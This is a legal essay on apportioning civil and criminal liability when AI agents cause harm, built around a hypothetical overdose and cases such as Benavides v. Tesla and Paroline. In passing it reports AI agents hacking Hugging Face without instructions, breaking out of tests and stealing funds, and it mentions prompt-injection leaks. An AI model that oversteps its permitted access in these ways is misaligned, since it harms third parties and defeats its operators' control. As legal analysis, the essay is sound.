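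English courts also consider causation and fault together. In *Tomkins v Royal Mail Group plc* (2005), which concerned a claimant's own carelessness, the High Court first assessed each party's causal contribution. It then decided what division was just and equitable, and only at this step considered how far the defendants had fallen below a reasonable standard. In the dosing case, the four parties' causal contributions would be roughly equal, so their shares would depend largely on fault.

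Conduct that did not contribute to the harm has a smaller role in dividing the loss. Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution* reports that in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International*, the Court of Appeal allowed judges to consider such conduct but wanted its influence limited. Suppose the deployer lied to investigators about the missing cap. A judge might slightly increase the deployer's share of the loss, but because the lie came after the overdose, it could not justify making the deployer pay for most of the loss.

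### When the victim was careless

The patient normally takes one tablet and received ten. A court might decide that a careful person would have phoned the clinic before swallowing them. If it assigned 10% of the responsibility to the patient, the award would fall to €90,000 in England and in American states with pure comparative negligence. Many other American states reduce the award in the same way but bar the claim once the victim's share reaches 50% or 51%. A few American jurisdictions still follow the rule of contributory negligence, under which the patient would recover nothing.

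Reallocation can reduce the award further. Some American rules make a careless victim absorb part of an insolvent party's share. If the patient bears 10% of the responsibility and the other parties keep the same proportions, the developer bears 18%, the insolvent deployer 36%, the tool provider 9% and the clinic 27%. The patient has 10 of the 64 percentage points left after excluding the deployer, so would absorb about €5,600 of the missing €36,000 and recover about €84,400.

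The UKJT thinks a user's carelessness can reduce an award for AI harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say the result will depend on whether the user was a business and how far it checked the AI's output. Mills & Reeve add that courts are less likely to find non-commercial users negligent. This seems right for our patient, who had never seen the agent and could reasonably have assumed the clinic meant to change the dose.

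### Can causal measures set the shares?

A court that calculates shares from the causal facts may not get shares that add up to the loss. Chockler and Halpern consider basing the shares on degree of responsibility, which depends on how many other changes would make a cause decisive. Suppose Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so perhaps each should pay $50. In the dosing case, though, each of the four lapses has a degree of 1, so charging each party on that basis would collect €400,000 for a €100,000 loss.

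The Shapley value avoids this problem. It comes from game theory, where, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, it was originally a way to share a surplus fairly among people who had produced it together. To divide a loss instead, we imagine adding the parties' lapses one at a time, in every possible order. Let v(S) be 1 if the lapses in a group S are enough for an overdose without the other parties' lapses, and 0 if they are not. Then:

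Shapley value of a party = average over all orders of [v(earlier parties and this party) − v(earlier parties)]

The difference in brackets is the party's marginal contribution. If all the lapses together cause the harm, and no harm occurs when there are no lapses, the values add up to 1.

The four parties in the dosing case can be ordered in 24 ways. The overdose requires all four lapses, so it always occurs when the last party's lapse is added. Each party comes last in six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 6/24, or one quarter. Under this method, each would pay €25,000.

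If we consider only the two tools in the two-source variant, whichever error comes first is enough for the overdose. Each comes first in half the orders, so each tool provider has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as its degree of responsibility. If we include the missing cap and the careless approval but leave out the developer, as in the earlier equation, a tool's error completes the overdose only when it comes third and the other tool's error comes last. This happens in two of the 24 orders, so each tool provider's value is 1/12, and the deployer and the clinic each have 5/12.

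These numbers are hard to justify as shares of a debt. If only one tool had been wrong, its provider, the deployer and the clinic would each have owed a third, or €33,333. Because a second provider made the same mistake, the first provider's share falls to €8,333 and the deployer's rises to €41,667, even though the deployer did nothing worse.

The Shapley value also depends on how many companies we count. If the developer and the deployer were one company, three parties would each owe a third, and the merged company would pay €33,333 instead of the €50,000 the two would have paid together. The order in which the causes acted doesn't affect the value. In the second-agent variant, each deployer's breach would have been enough without the other's, so each deployer's value is 1/2 even though the second agent issued nothing. A court would have to exclude the second deployer with something like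 the NESS test before calculating the shares.

Calculation can become difficult in larger systems, since 20 parties can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut for a model in which cancellations spread through a network. The shortcut gives more weight to parties that appear on many possible paths of cancellation, especially short ones, and these weights equal the Shapley values. Parties that only suffer losses have no liability. This method could be useful for something like a long supply chain of agents, but it wouldn't help a court distinguish between our four parties.

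The lapses in the dosing case are symmetric, because swapping any two of them would not change which combinations produce an overdose. A measure based only on those combinations therefore gives no basis for assigning one party a larger share of the loss than another. To justify 40% for the deployer and 10% for the tool provider, a court has to consider something else, such as what each knew or how easily each could have taken care.

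Weighting the parties by the risk they added is one way to break the tie. So far we have assumed that each safeguard would certainly have worked. Suppose instead that, with the other three lapses unchanged, a careful model would still have let the overdose through 20% of the time, an up-to-date dose checker 1%, an attentive clinician 5% and the cap never. The developer's lapse then raised the risk from 20% to 100%, an increase of 80 percentage points. The other increases are 99 points for the tool provider, 95 for the clinic and 100 for the deployer. Dividing the loss in proportion to these increases gives:

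| Party | Assumed shares | Shapley value | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €20,000 | €25,000 | €21,390 |
| Deployer | €40,000 | €25,000 | €26,738 |
| Tool provider | €10,000 | €25,000 | €26,471 |
| Clinic | €30,000 | €25,000 | €25,401 |

The shares are no longer equal, but the difference does not reflect fault. The tool provider pays more than the developer because an up-to-date version of its service would have caught more errors. A company that let a strong safeguard lapse would owe more than one that let a weak safeguard lapse, which is a poor incentive. In the two-source variant, correcting only one tool would not reduce the risk, so neither provider would owe anything.

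Added risk is more useful when the parties are alternative sources of the same harm, as with the employers in *Barker*, because each party's share of the risk is then a fair estimate of its share of the injuries. But in the dosing case, an overdose happens only when all four parties contribute to it, and the risk figures mainly measure how good their safeguards would have been.

### A driver and a manufacturer: *Benavides v. Tesla*

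A Florida jury had to make a similar division in August 2025. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the accident, which happened in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

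Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was to blame. Before the trial, the judge largely rejected this argument as a reason to dismiss the main claims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury thought Autopilot had helped McGee take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

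The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the compensatory damages as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, a total of $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of this, or about $42.6 million. The Express Tribune (2025) notes that McGee was not a defendant and did not have to pay his share under the verdict. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida generally uses several liability. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, less any credit for the settlement.

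A Shapley calculation would probably have divided the loss equally because, on the jury's view of the facts, the crash required both an inattentive driver and a system that failed to keep him attentive or warn him. Tesla would then have owed $64.5 million, about $22 million more than it owed under the verdict. The jury evidently thought the driver, McGee, had behaved worse than Tesla.

The comparison is complicated because the plaintiffs did not have to prove that Tesla was careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that supports Tesla's appeal, emphasises that the case went to trial only on strict liability. Jurors had to compare a driver's carelessness with a product defect, and there is no common unit for the two. They could still settle on a percentage, but it does not show how they weighed what Tesla knew against how badly its system performed.

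The division of responsibility also affects the dispute over the $200 million the jury awarded in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July to overturn the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but $387 million, more than the jury awarded, if based on the full $129 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues against any punitive damages, partly because the jury found the driver mainly responsible, and proposes a one-to-one limit if the court allows them.

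If a jury treated the clinic as the *Benavides* jury treated McGee, it might assign the clinic 67% of the responsibility for the overdose and the three companies 33%. Under several liability, the patient would then lose €67,000 if the clinic were uninsured. *Benavides* does not show how to divide the 33% among a developer, a deployer and a tool provider, because Tesla supplied both the car and its driver-assistance system.

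### Shares for an AI system that cannot pay

Some jurors may want to assign part of the responsibility to the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when they cannot. They had 199 Americans, recruited online, each read two short stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it.

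About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. One of them first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, this participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. A victim with a $100,000 loss would be entitled to $75,000 under the new division, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share.

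How common this is depends on the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that in 71 of the 97 responses that blamed the AI, or 73%, some of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. But most people would expect everyone's share to rise a little after one party drops out. In 26 of 95 responses, or 27%, the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional increase would give them. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias because it does not assume that the deployer should take on the AI's entire share.

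The researchers propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help the victim when jurors shift the AI's share of responsibility to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because the victim's own share is deducted from the award.

The experiment found little evidence that jurors who know about joint and several liability would invent a little fault for a rich deployer so that it has to pay for everyone. Telling participants how their percentages would affect payments under that rule made them an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the deployer at fault, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5. Across all four rules tested, the average shift towards a result that favoured the victim was 3.9 points. One participant reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim,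 and gave much the same explanation as before. Real jurors might behave differently after weeks of listening to an injured person.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires courts to divide liability between the developers and deployers of AI systems according to their relative fault. It covers discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system materially influenced. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. The law also generally voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other company, although both can still buy insurance.

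This gives courts a clearer instruction than they have for most AI harms, but no method for measuring relative fault. It also doesn't create joint and several liability, so a claimant would need to rely on existing law for that. The dosing case would fall outside these rules because it concerns a careless injury rather than discrimination.

### One offender among thousands: *Paroline v. United States*

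Percentages are hardest to assign when thousands of people contribute to one loss. *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a man who pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim the courts called Amy. She asked for nearly $3.4 million for lost income and treatment, under a statute that requires offenders to compensate their victims. Thousands of others had possessed images of her, and she did not know who Paroline was.

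Nobody could show that Amy's losses would have been smaller without Paroline, so the trial court awarded her nothing. An appeals court held him liable for the full amount. Amy had argued for full liability on the ground that each offender belonged to a group whose combined conduct was enough to cause the whole loss, which resembles the argument about the people pushing a car or a bus.

The Supreme Court accepted that the law sometimes needs such reasoning, because otherwise a victim could lose a claim merely because too many people had harmed her. But it refused to make Paroline pay for the harm all the offenders had caused, since he had not acted together with most of the others and had no practical way to recover contribution from them. The Court told judges to order an amount that reflected his "relative role in the causal process" and was neither severe nor merely symbolic. They could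 consider how many offenders there were, how many images he had, and whether he had distributed any.

Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented, doubted that anyone could calculate Paroline's share of Amy's losses. One estimate put it at 1 in 71,000, or $47, the kind of trivial sum the majority wanted to avoid. When lower courts had awarded Amy less than her full losses, the amounts had ranged from $50 to $530,000. Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have made Paroline liable for the full amount and let him pay in instalments. In 2018 Congress kept the test of relative role but set a minimum of $3,000 for each offender. The minimum makes small awards worth collecting, but it isn't based on any measurement of what one person caused.

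Paroline v. United States interprets a criminal statute, and the Court warned against applying tort concepts mechanically in that setting, but its reasoning is still relevant to large groups of AI agents. Suppose 700 separate companies had each run one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the damage came to €7 million. If the companies were equally at fault, each would owe €10,000 under several liability, and the victim might need 700 successful claims to recover everything. Under joint and several liability, one company could owe the full €7 million. It would probably have a right to contribution, which the defendant in Paroline lacked, but that right would be of little use if pursuing each of the other 699 companies cost more than €10,000.

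## Criminal liability when an AI agent acts without instructions

Criminal law does not divide guilt among offenders, although courts can divide the amount they owe. Paroline had already pleaded guilty when the courts argued about his share. A civil court could assign the deployer in the dosing case 40% of the responsibility for the overdose, but a jury in a criminal trial cannot find it partly guilty. Several people can each be fully guilty of the same killing. The victim's own carelessness does not make any of them less guilty, although a judge may consider it when choosing the sentence.

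Suppose now that the overdose kills the patient. Many offences based on carelessness require a death, so a prosecutor might not pursue the original case, in which the patient was injured but survived.

### What the prosecution has to prove

Many prosecutions would fail on the standard of proof alone. From their reruns, the investigators estimated a probability of at most 78% that the stale dose data made the difference. That leaves at least a 22% chance that the patient would have taken the overdose anyway, which is a reasonable doubt. The special rules for untraceable causes do not help the prosecution either. If two hunters fire independently and nobody can tell whose pellet killed a man, a criminal court has to acquit both of killing him.

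The prosecution usually also has to prove a guilty state of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many US states, distinguishes four such states. Someone who alters the record in order to kill the patient acts purposely. Someone who alters it for another reason, but is practically certain that the patient will die, acts knowingly. A manager who realises that the agent may issue fatal doses, and runs it anyway without a good reason, acts recklessly. A manager who should have realised this but didn't acts negligently, but only if the failure was a gross departure from reasonable care.

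### Causing a death

In *Burrage v United States*, a man sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-term drug user who died after a binge in which he also took several other drugs. The statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug sold. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that Banka would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that "results from" requires but-for causation, so the 20-year minimum did not apply.

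The government wanted a looser test based on contribution. Justice Scalia objected in his opinion that nobody could tell how large a contribution was enough, and that this uncertainty did not fit with proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court did not decide what should happen if the heroin and another drug would each have killed Banka by itself. The two-source variant has the same structure, so *Burrage* neither supports nor rules out convicting a tool provider in that case.

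Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code also starts with the but-for test. When two attackers each strike a fatal blow, its official commentary describes the result as death from two mortal blows, which makes each blow a but-for cause. A prosecutor could similarly describe the patient's death as the result of two wrong database entries. A precise enough description can make almost anything a cause, as with an overdose "at nine o'clock", but in criminal law the required mental state protects most innocent contributors from liability.

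The section then requires comparing what happened with what the defendant intended or risked. Even if the two differ, the defendant can still be guilty when the harm was of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on liability. For offences that require no guilty mind, the result must be a probable consequence of the conduct. The comparison resembles the risk rule in tort, except that for a purposeful or knowing crime, what happened is compared with what the defendant had in mind.

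### When someone else acts last

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an informed adult who freely chose to inject. The judges thought someone who supplies a drug to such a person is never guilty of manslaughter if that person then takes it and dies.

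None of the parties in the dosing case can rely on this, for the same reasons as in tort. Neither the clinician nor the patient knew the dose was wrong, and an AI agent's choice does not count as a free human act.

In *Empress Car* (1998), the House of Lords had been much more willing to hold a defendant responsible despite a stranger's act. A company kept diesel in a yard that drained into a river, and the tank's tap had no lock. An unknown person opened it, and the diesel reached the river. The company was guilty of causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann distinguished ordinary events, which include vandalism, from extraordinary ones such as a terrorist attack. The judges in *Kennedy* later declined to apply this reasoning to manslaughter, because *Empress Car* concerned a pollution offence that did not require a guilty mind.

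The reasoning in *Empress* would apply well to a similar offence involving AI. If a statute made it a crime to cause a leak of medical records, a deployer could hardly argue that a prompt injection attack was extraordinary, since such attacks are now about as familiar as vandalism.

Words can also cause a death. In *Commonwealth v Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself. Roy had stopped partway through the attempt, and Carter told him by phone to go back. The trial judge found that her words caused his death. The court thought her pressure had overcome the will of Roy, who was young and mentally ill, so his act was not a free choice like Bosque's.

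A chatbot's words could influence a vulnerable person in the same way, so *Carter* may help a prosecutor with causation, though it helps less with the mental state. Carter knew what Roy was doing while they spoke. A chatbot's developer normally knows nothing about the particular conversation, so the prosecution would have to show that the company was reckless earlier, when it released the product or ignored reports of similar conversations.

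### Innocent agency

Under the long-standing doctrine of innocent agency, criminal law treats a person as the perpetrator if they get someone incapable of guilt, such as a young child or someone who has been tricked, to do the act.

The leading old case is *R v Michael* (1840). A mother wanted to kill her baby, who was in the care of a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Days later, the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder.

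The doctrine may not cover AI agents if read literally, because the Model Penal Code's version refers to an innocent or irresponsible "person". This hardly matters, since a court can treat the agent as a tool instead. Someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is as guilty as someone who writes a program to do it. The user is no less guilty if the agent chooses every step of the theft. In *Michael*, nobody told the boy to give the baby anything, but the mother was still guilty because she had intended the death and supplied the poison.

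The same reasoning does not apply to Alice, who never wanted her assistant to hack anyone, or to a user who asks an agent to make some money and later learns that it has stolen money from a bank account. Neither user had the guilty mind that the doctrine requires.

Some users will fall between these cases. If a user tells an agent to get the money and hide how it did so, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to deliberately avoid confirming it. A user who never thought about the agent's methods meets neither requirement.

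In 2010, Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, proposed holding programmers and users liable for an AI system's offence if it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. This would make more people liable, but courts could then convict a careless programmer of a crime that normally requires intent. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a comparable rule for human accomplices in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foreseeing another person's crime is only evidence of intending to help with it.

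### Conduct that would be criminal in a person

That leaves harmful acts that nobody intended but that would be crimes if a person did them. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who argues for strict liability, told Bloomberg that agents could do such things "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His claim would be too strong for civil law, because a careless company could still owe damages, but it is more persuasive for crimes that require intent.

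At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), he thought the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession.

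An employee who hacked Hugging Face, as Ohm imagines, would have a guilty mind. Since *New York Central v United States* (1909), federal courts have been able to convict a company of an employee's crime if the employee was doing the company's work and meant at least partly to benefit it. Ohm's imaginary employee would therefore make OpenAI guilty too. But an AI agent has no mental state that the law recognises, so there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm sees a place for criminal law but thinks the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit it.

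The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, has a provision covering people who recklessly cause damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable under this provision if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the company intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

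The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. In *United States v Morris* (1991), a student released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers, doing far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 civil case, Porsche had likewise meant to send the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. A developer that tells its agents to hack a test system has authorised them to enter only that system. If they break into another company's servers, the developer may have been reckless about the intrusion without intending it.

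Justice Department policy explicitly requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit on computer crime, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agent hacks without instructions could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents, any further hack is at least "knowing".

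Kajunju is right that repeated incidents change what companies know, but it is debatable whether they know enough. Suppose one test in 1,000 ends with an agent breaking into an outside system, and a developer runs 10,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is over 99.99%. The developer is practically certain that a break-in will happen, but does not expect one in any particular test. A construction company may be just as certain that some worker will die over thirty years of building, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing that worker. The two companies differ in how good their reasons and precautions are. That difference bears on whether they were reckless, but recklessness would not satisfy the hacking statute's requirement of intentional access.

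### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, the day after Ohm testified, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the statute. The bill sets separate tests for the companies or people who run an agent and for those who develop it (Mills 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

| | Conduct | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
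| Operator | Running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Knowingly |
| Developer | Failing to put reasonable safeguards in place | Knew, or had reason to know, what the system could do |

The operator's test is unclear about whose recklessness matters. If it is the agent's, courts would have to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk, and an operator could be guilty without suspecting anything. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, implies that the operator must know its agent will recklessly cause such damage. That would protect Alice, but also most operators until their agents had caused trouble.

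The developer's test is easier to meet, because "reason to know" is a negligence standard. A developer could be guilty even if nobody on its staff expected a hack. This test is broader than Hawley's early description of the bill, which Roll Call summarised as liability for reckless design. A company that tests its models' hacking abilities knows that they can hack, so a trial would mostly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is close to an ordinary negligence case, except for the standard of proof and the possibility of prison. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail if their products cause harm.

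A prosecutor would probably still have to prove causation. If courts applied the reasoning in *Burrage*, a developer that skipped a reasonable safeguard could defend itself by raising a reasonable doubt about whether the safeguard would have stopped the hack. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the dosing case unless an intruder or an agent had broken into the records.

### Recklessness and gross negligence

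Existing law can already impose criminal liability for deaths and injuries without intent. In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive, compares the AI companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. If it killed a neighbour, a reckless owner might be guilty of manslaughter even though the tiger chose whom to attack. The same could be true of a company whose agent kills someone, which would make the gap Weil describes narrower than his statement suggests.

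Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a company's internal documents are important evidence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their risk assessment and containment measures before they weaken any safeguard. A careful assessment is good evidence that the company took the risk seriously, but a poor one could lead to a conviction because it would prove that someone knew about the danger and went ahead.

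English law does not require awareness of the risk for gross negligence manslaughter. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that his patient's breathing tube had come loose. The House of Lords upheld his conviction and held that the jury should decide whether the carelessness was bad enough to be a crime.

The clinician who approved the overdose would have a good defence. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not properly examine images that showed swelling in a seven-year-old boy's eyes, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned from a proper examination. The clinician likewise did not know that the prescription said 50 milligrams, so under *Rose* they may be less likely to be convicted than someone who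 read the prescription and approved it anyway.

A prosecutor might have a stronger case against the deployer. Suppose the engineer who switched off the cap had just read a report showing that it had blocked nine fatal doses that month. The danger would then be obvious from what the engineer already knew, and the case would be much closer to *Adomako*.

Some offences do not require proof that the defendant caused harm. Many American states punish reckless endangerment, which requires only that the defendant's reckless conduct put someone in danger. A prosecutor could charge the deployer's engineer with this even if the patient never took the tablets, and would not have to show that the cap would have saved anyone.

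### Offences for companies

In a large company, it may be that no one person knows enough to be guilty. One engineer switches off a cap, another reads the reports, and a manager approves the budget. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. No individual has to be guilty, but senior managers' conduct must be a substantial part of the breach. The deployer might be guilty if its directors had decided to run the agent without a cap, but not if a junior engineer had switched the cap off against company policy.

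A more recent kind of offence punishes a company for failing to prevent someone else's crime. Under UK law since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if an employee or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures. A person has to commit the fraud, and an AI agent that deceives customers on its own initiative is not a person and cannot form a dishonest intention. The offence looks like a good model for AI agents, but Parliament would have to define the underlying offence by what the agent did, such as sending customers false statements.

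American proposals differ on whether liability should require a guilty mind. The GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. For the sexual content offence, the company must knowingly make such a chatbot available to minors, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*). Ohm would instead have Congress make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious injuries connected to AI-related cyber incidents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He presented this as a way to compensate people, which makes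 the lack of a guilty-mind requirement easier to accept.

The main objection to criminal offences without fault is that they punish people who did nothing blameworthy. Some legal systems still impose strict criminal liability on individuals. In *United States v Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rodents had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. He was not personally involved in the contamination, but he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250, which probably made the conviction easier to tolerate. Jailing an executive because an agent did something nobody could have predicted would be much harder to defend.

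The objection is weaker when only the company faces punishment, since a company cannot go to prison. But the public also takes a conviction to mean that the company did wrong, and a conviction would mean less if careful companies were convicted too. A defence for companies that can prove they took reasonable precautions would solve this by making liability depend on fault again. If the only penalty is a fine, lawmakers could also get much the same deterrence from civil penalties, which do not require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

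### The driver and the company in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, was looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found failures much like those in the dosing case. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the collision with the factory system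 on. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Based on the simulations, Herzberg would probably have lived if the braking had been on, so causation was probably not the main obstacle to a case against Uber. Even so, an Arizona county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which did not require proof that she caused the death, and received three years of probation.

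The Safety Board blamed the crash mainly on Vasquez's distraction, but also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to guard against inattentive operators. Those failures were spread across the company, whereas prosecutors had a video of Vasquez looking away from the road. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. In the dosing case, that person would be the clinician, although *Rose* might provide a defence in England.

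Uber may have had a good reason to disable the braking, since it was testing its own software and two braking systems can interfere with each other. But it chose to rely on one operator instead, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. A prosecutor could have argued that this was reckless, particularly if Uber's managers knew how often its operators looked away.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

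As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged a company or its staff over a crime that an AI agent chose by itself. Mills found no criminal charges over OpenAI's agents by mid-October, and California's case against the company is civil. Federal priorities make such a charge less likely for now. An executive order of 2 June directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack, including through agents, but the doctrine of innocent agency already covers most of those cases. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should concentrate on people who create models with the intent to commit crimes. That focus would exclude the developers in every recent incident in which an agent broke out of a test.

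Florida has gone furthest towards a criminal case. Attorney General James Uthmeier expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges, then filed a civil suit on 1 June, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. He accuses the company of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. A person carried out that shooting, so the case differs from one in which an agent hacks without instructions. To convict OpenAI as an accomplice under ordinary rules, prosecutors would generally have to show that someone at the company meant to help the gunman, which is unlikely if nobody there knew about his conversations with ChatGPT.

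Uthmeier has also proposed a statute that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. But the US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so OpenAI could not face punishment under this statute for the shooting, or under the Hawley–Murphy bill for the attack on Hugging Face.
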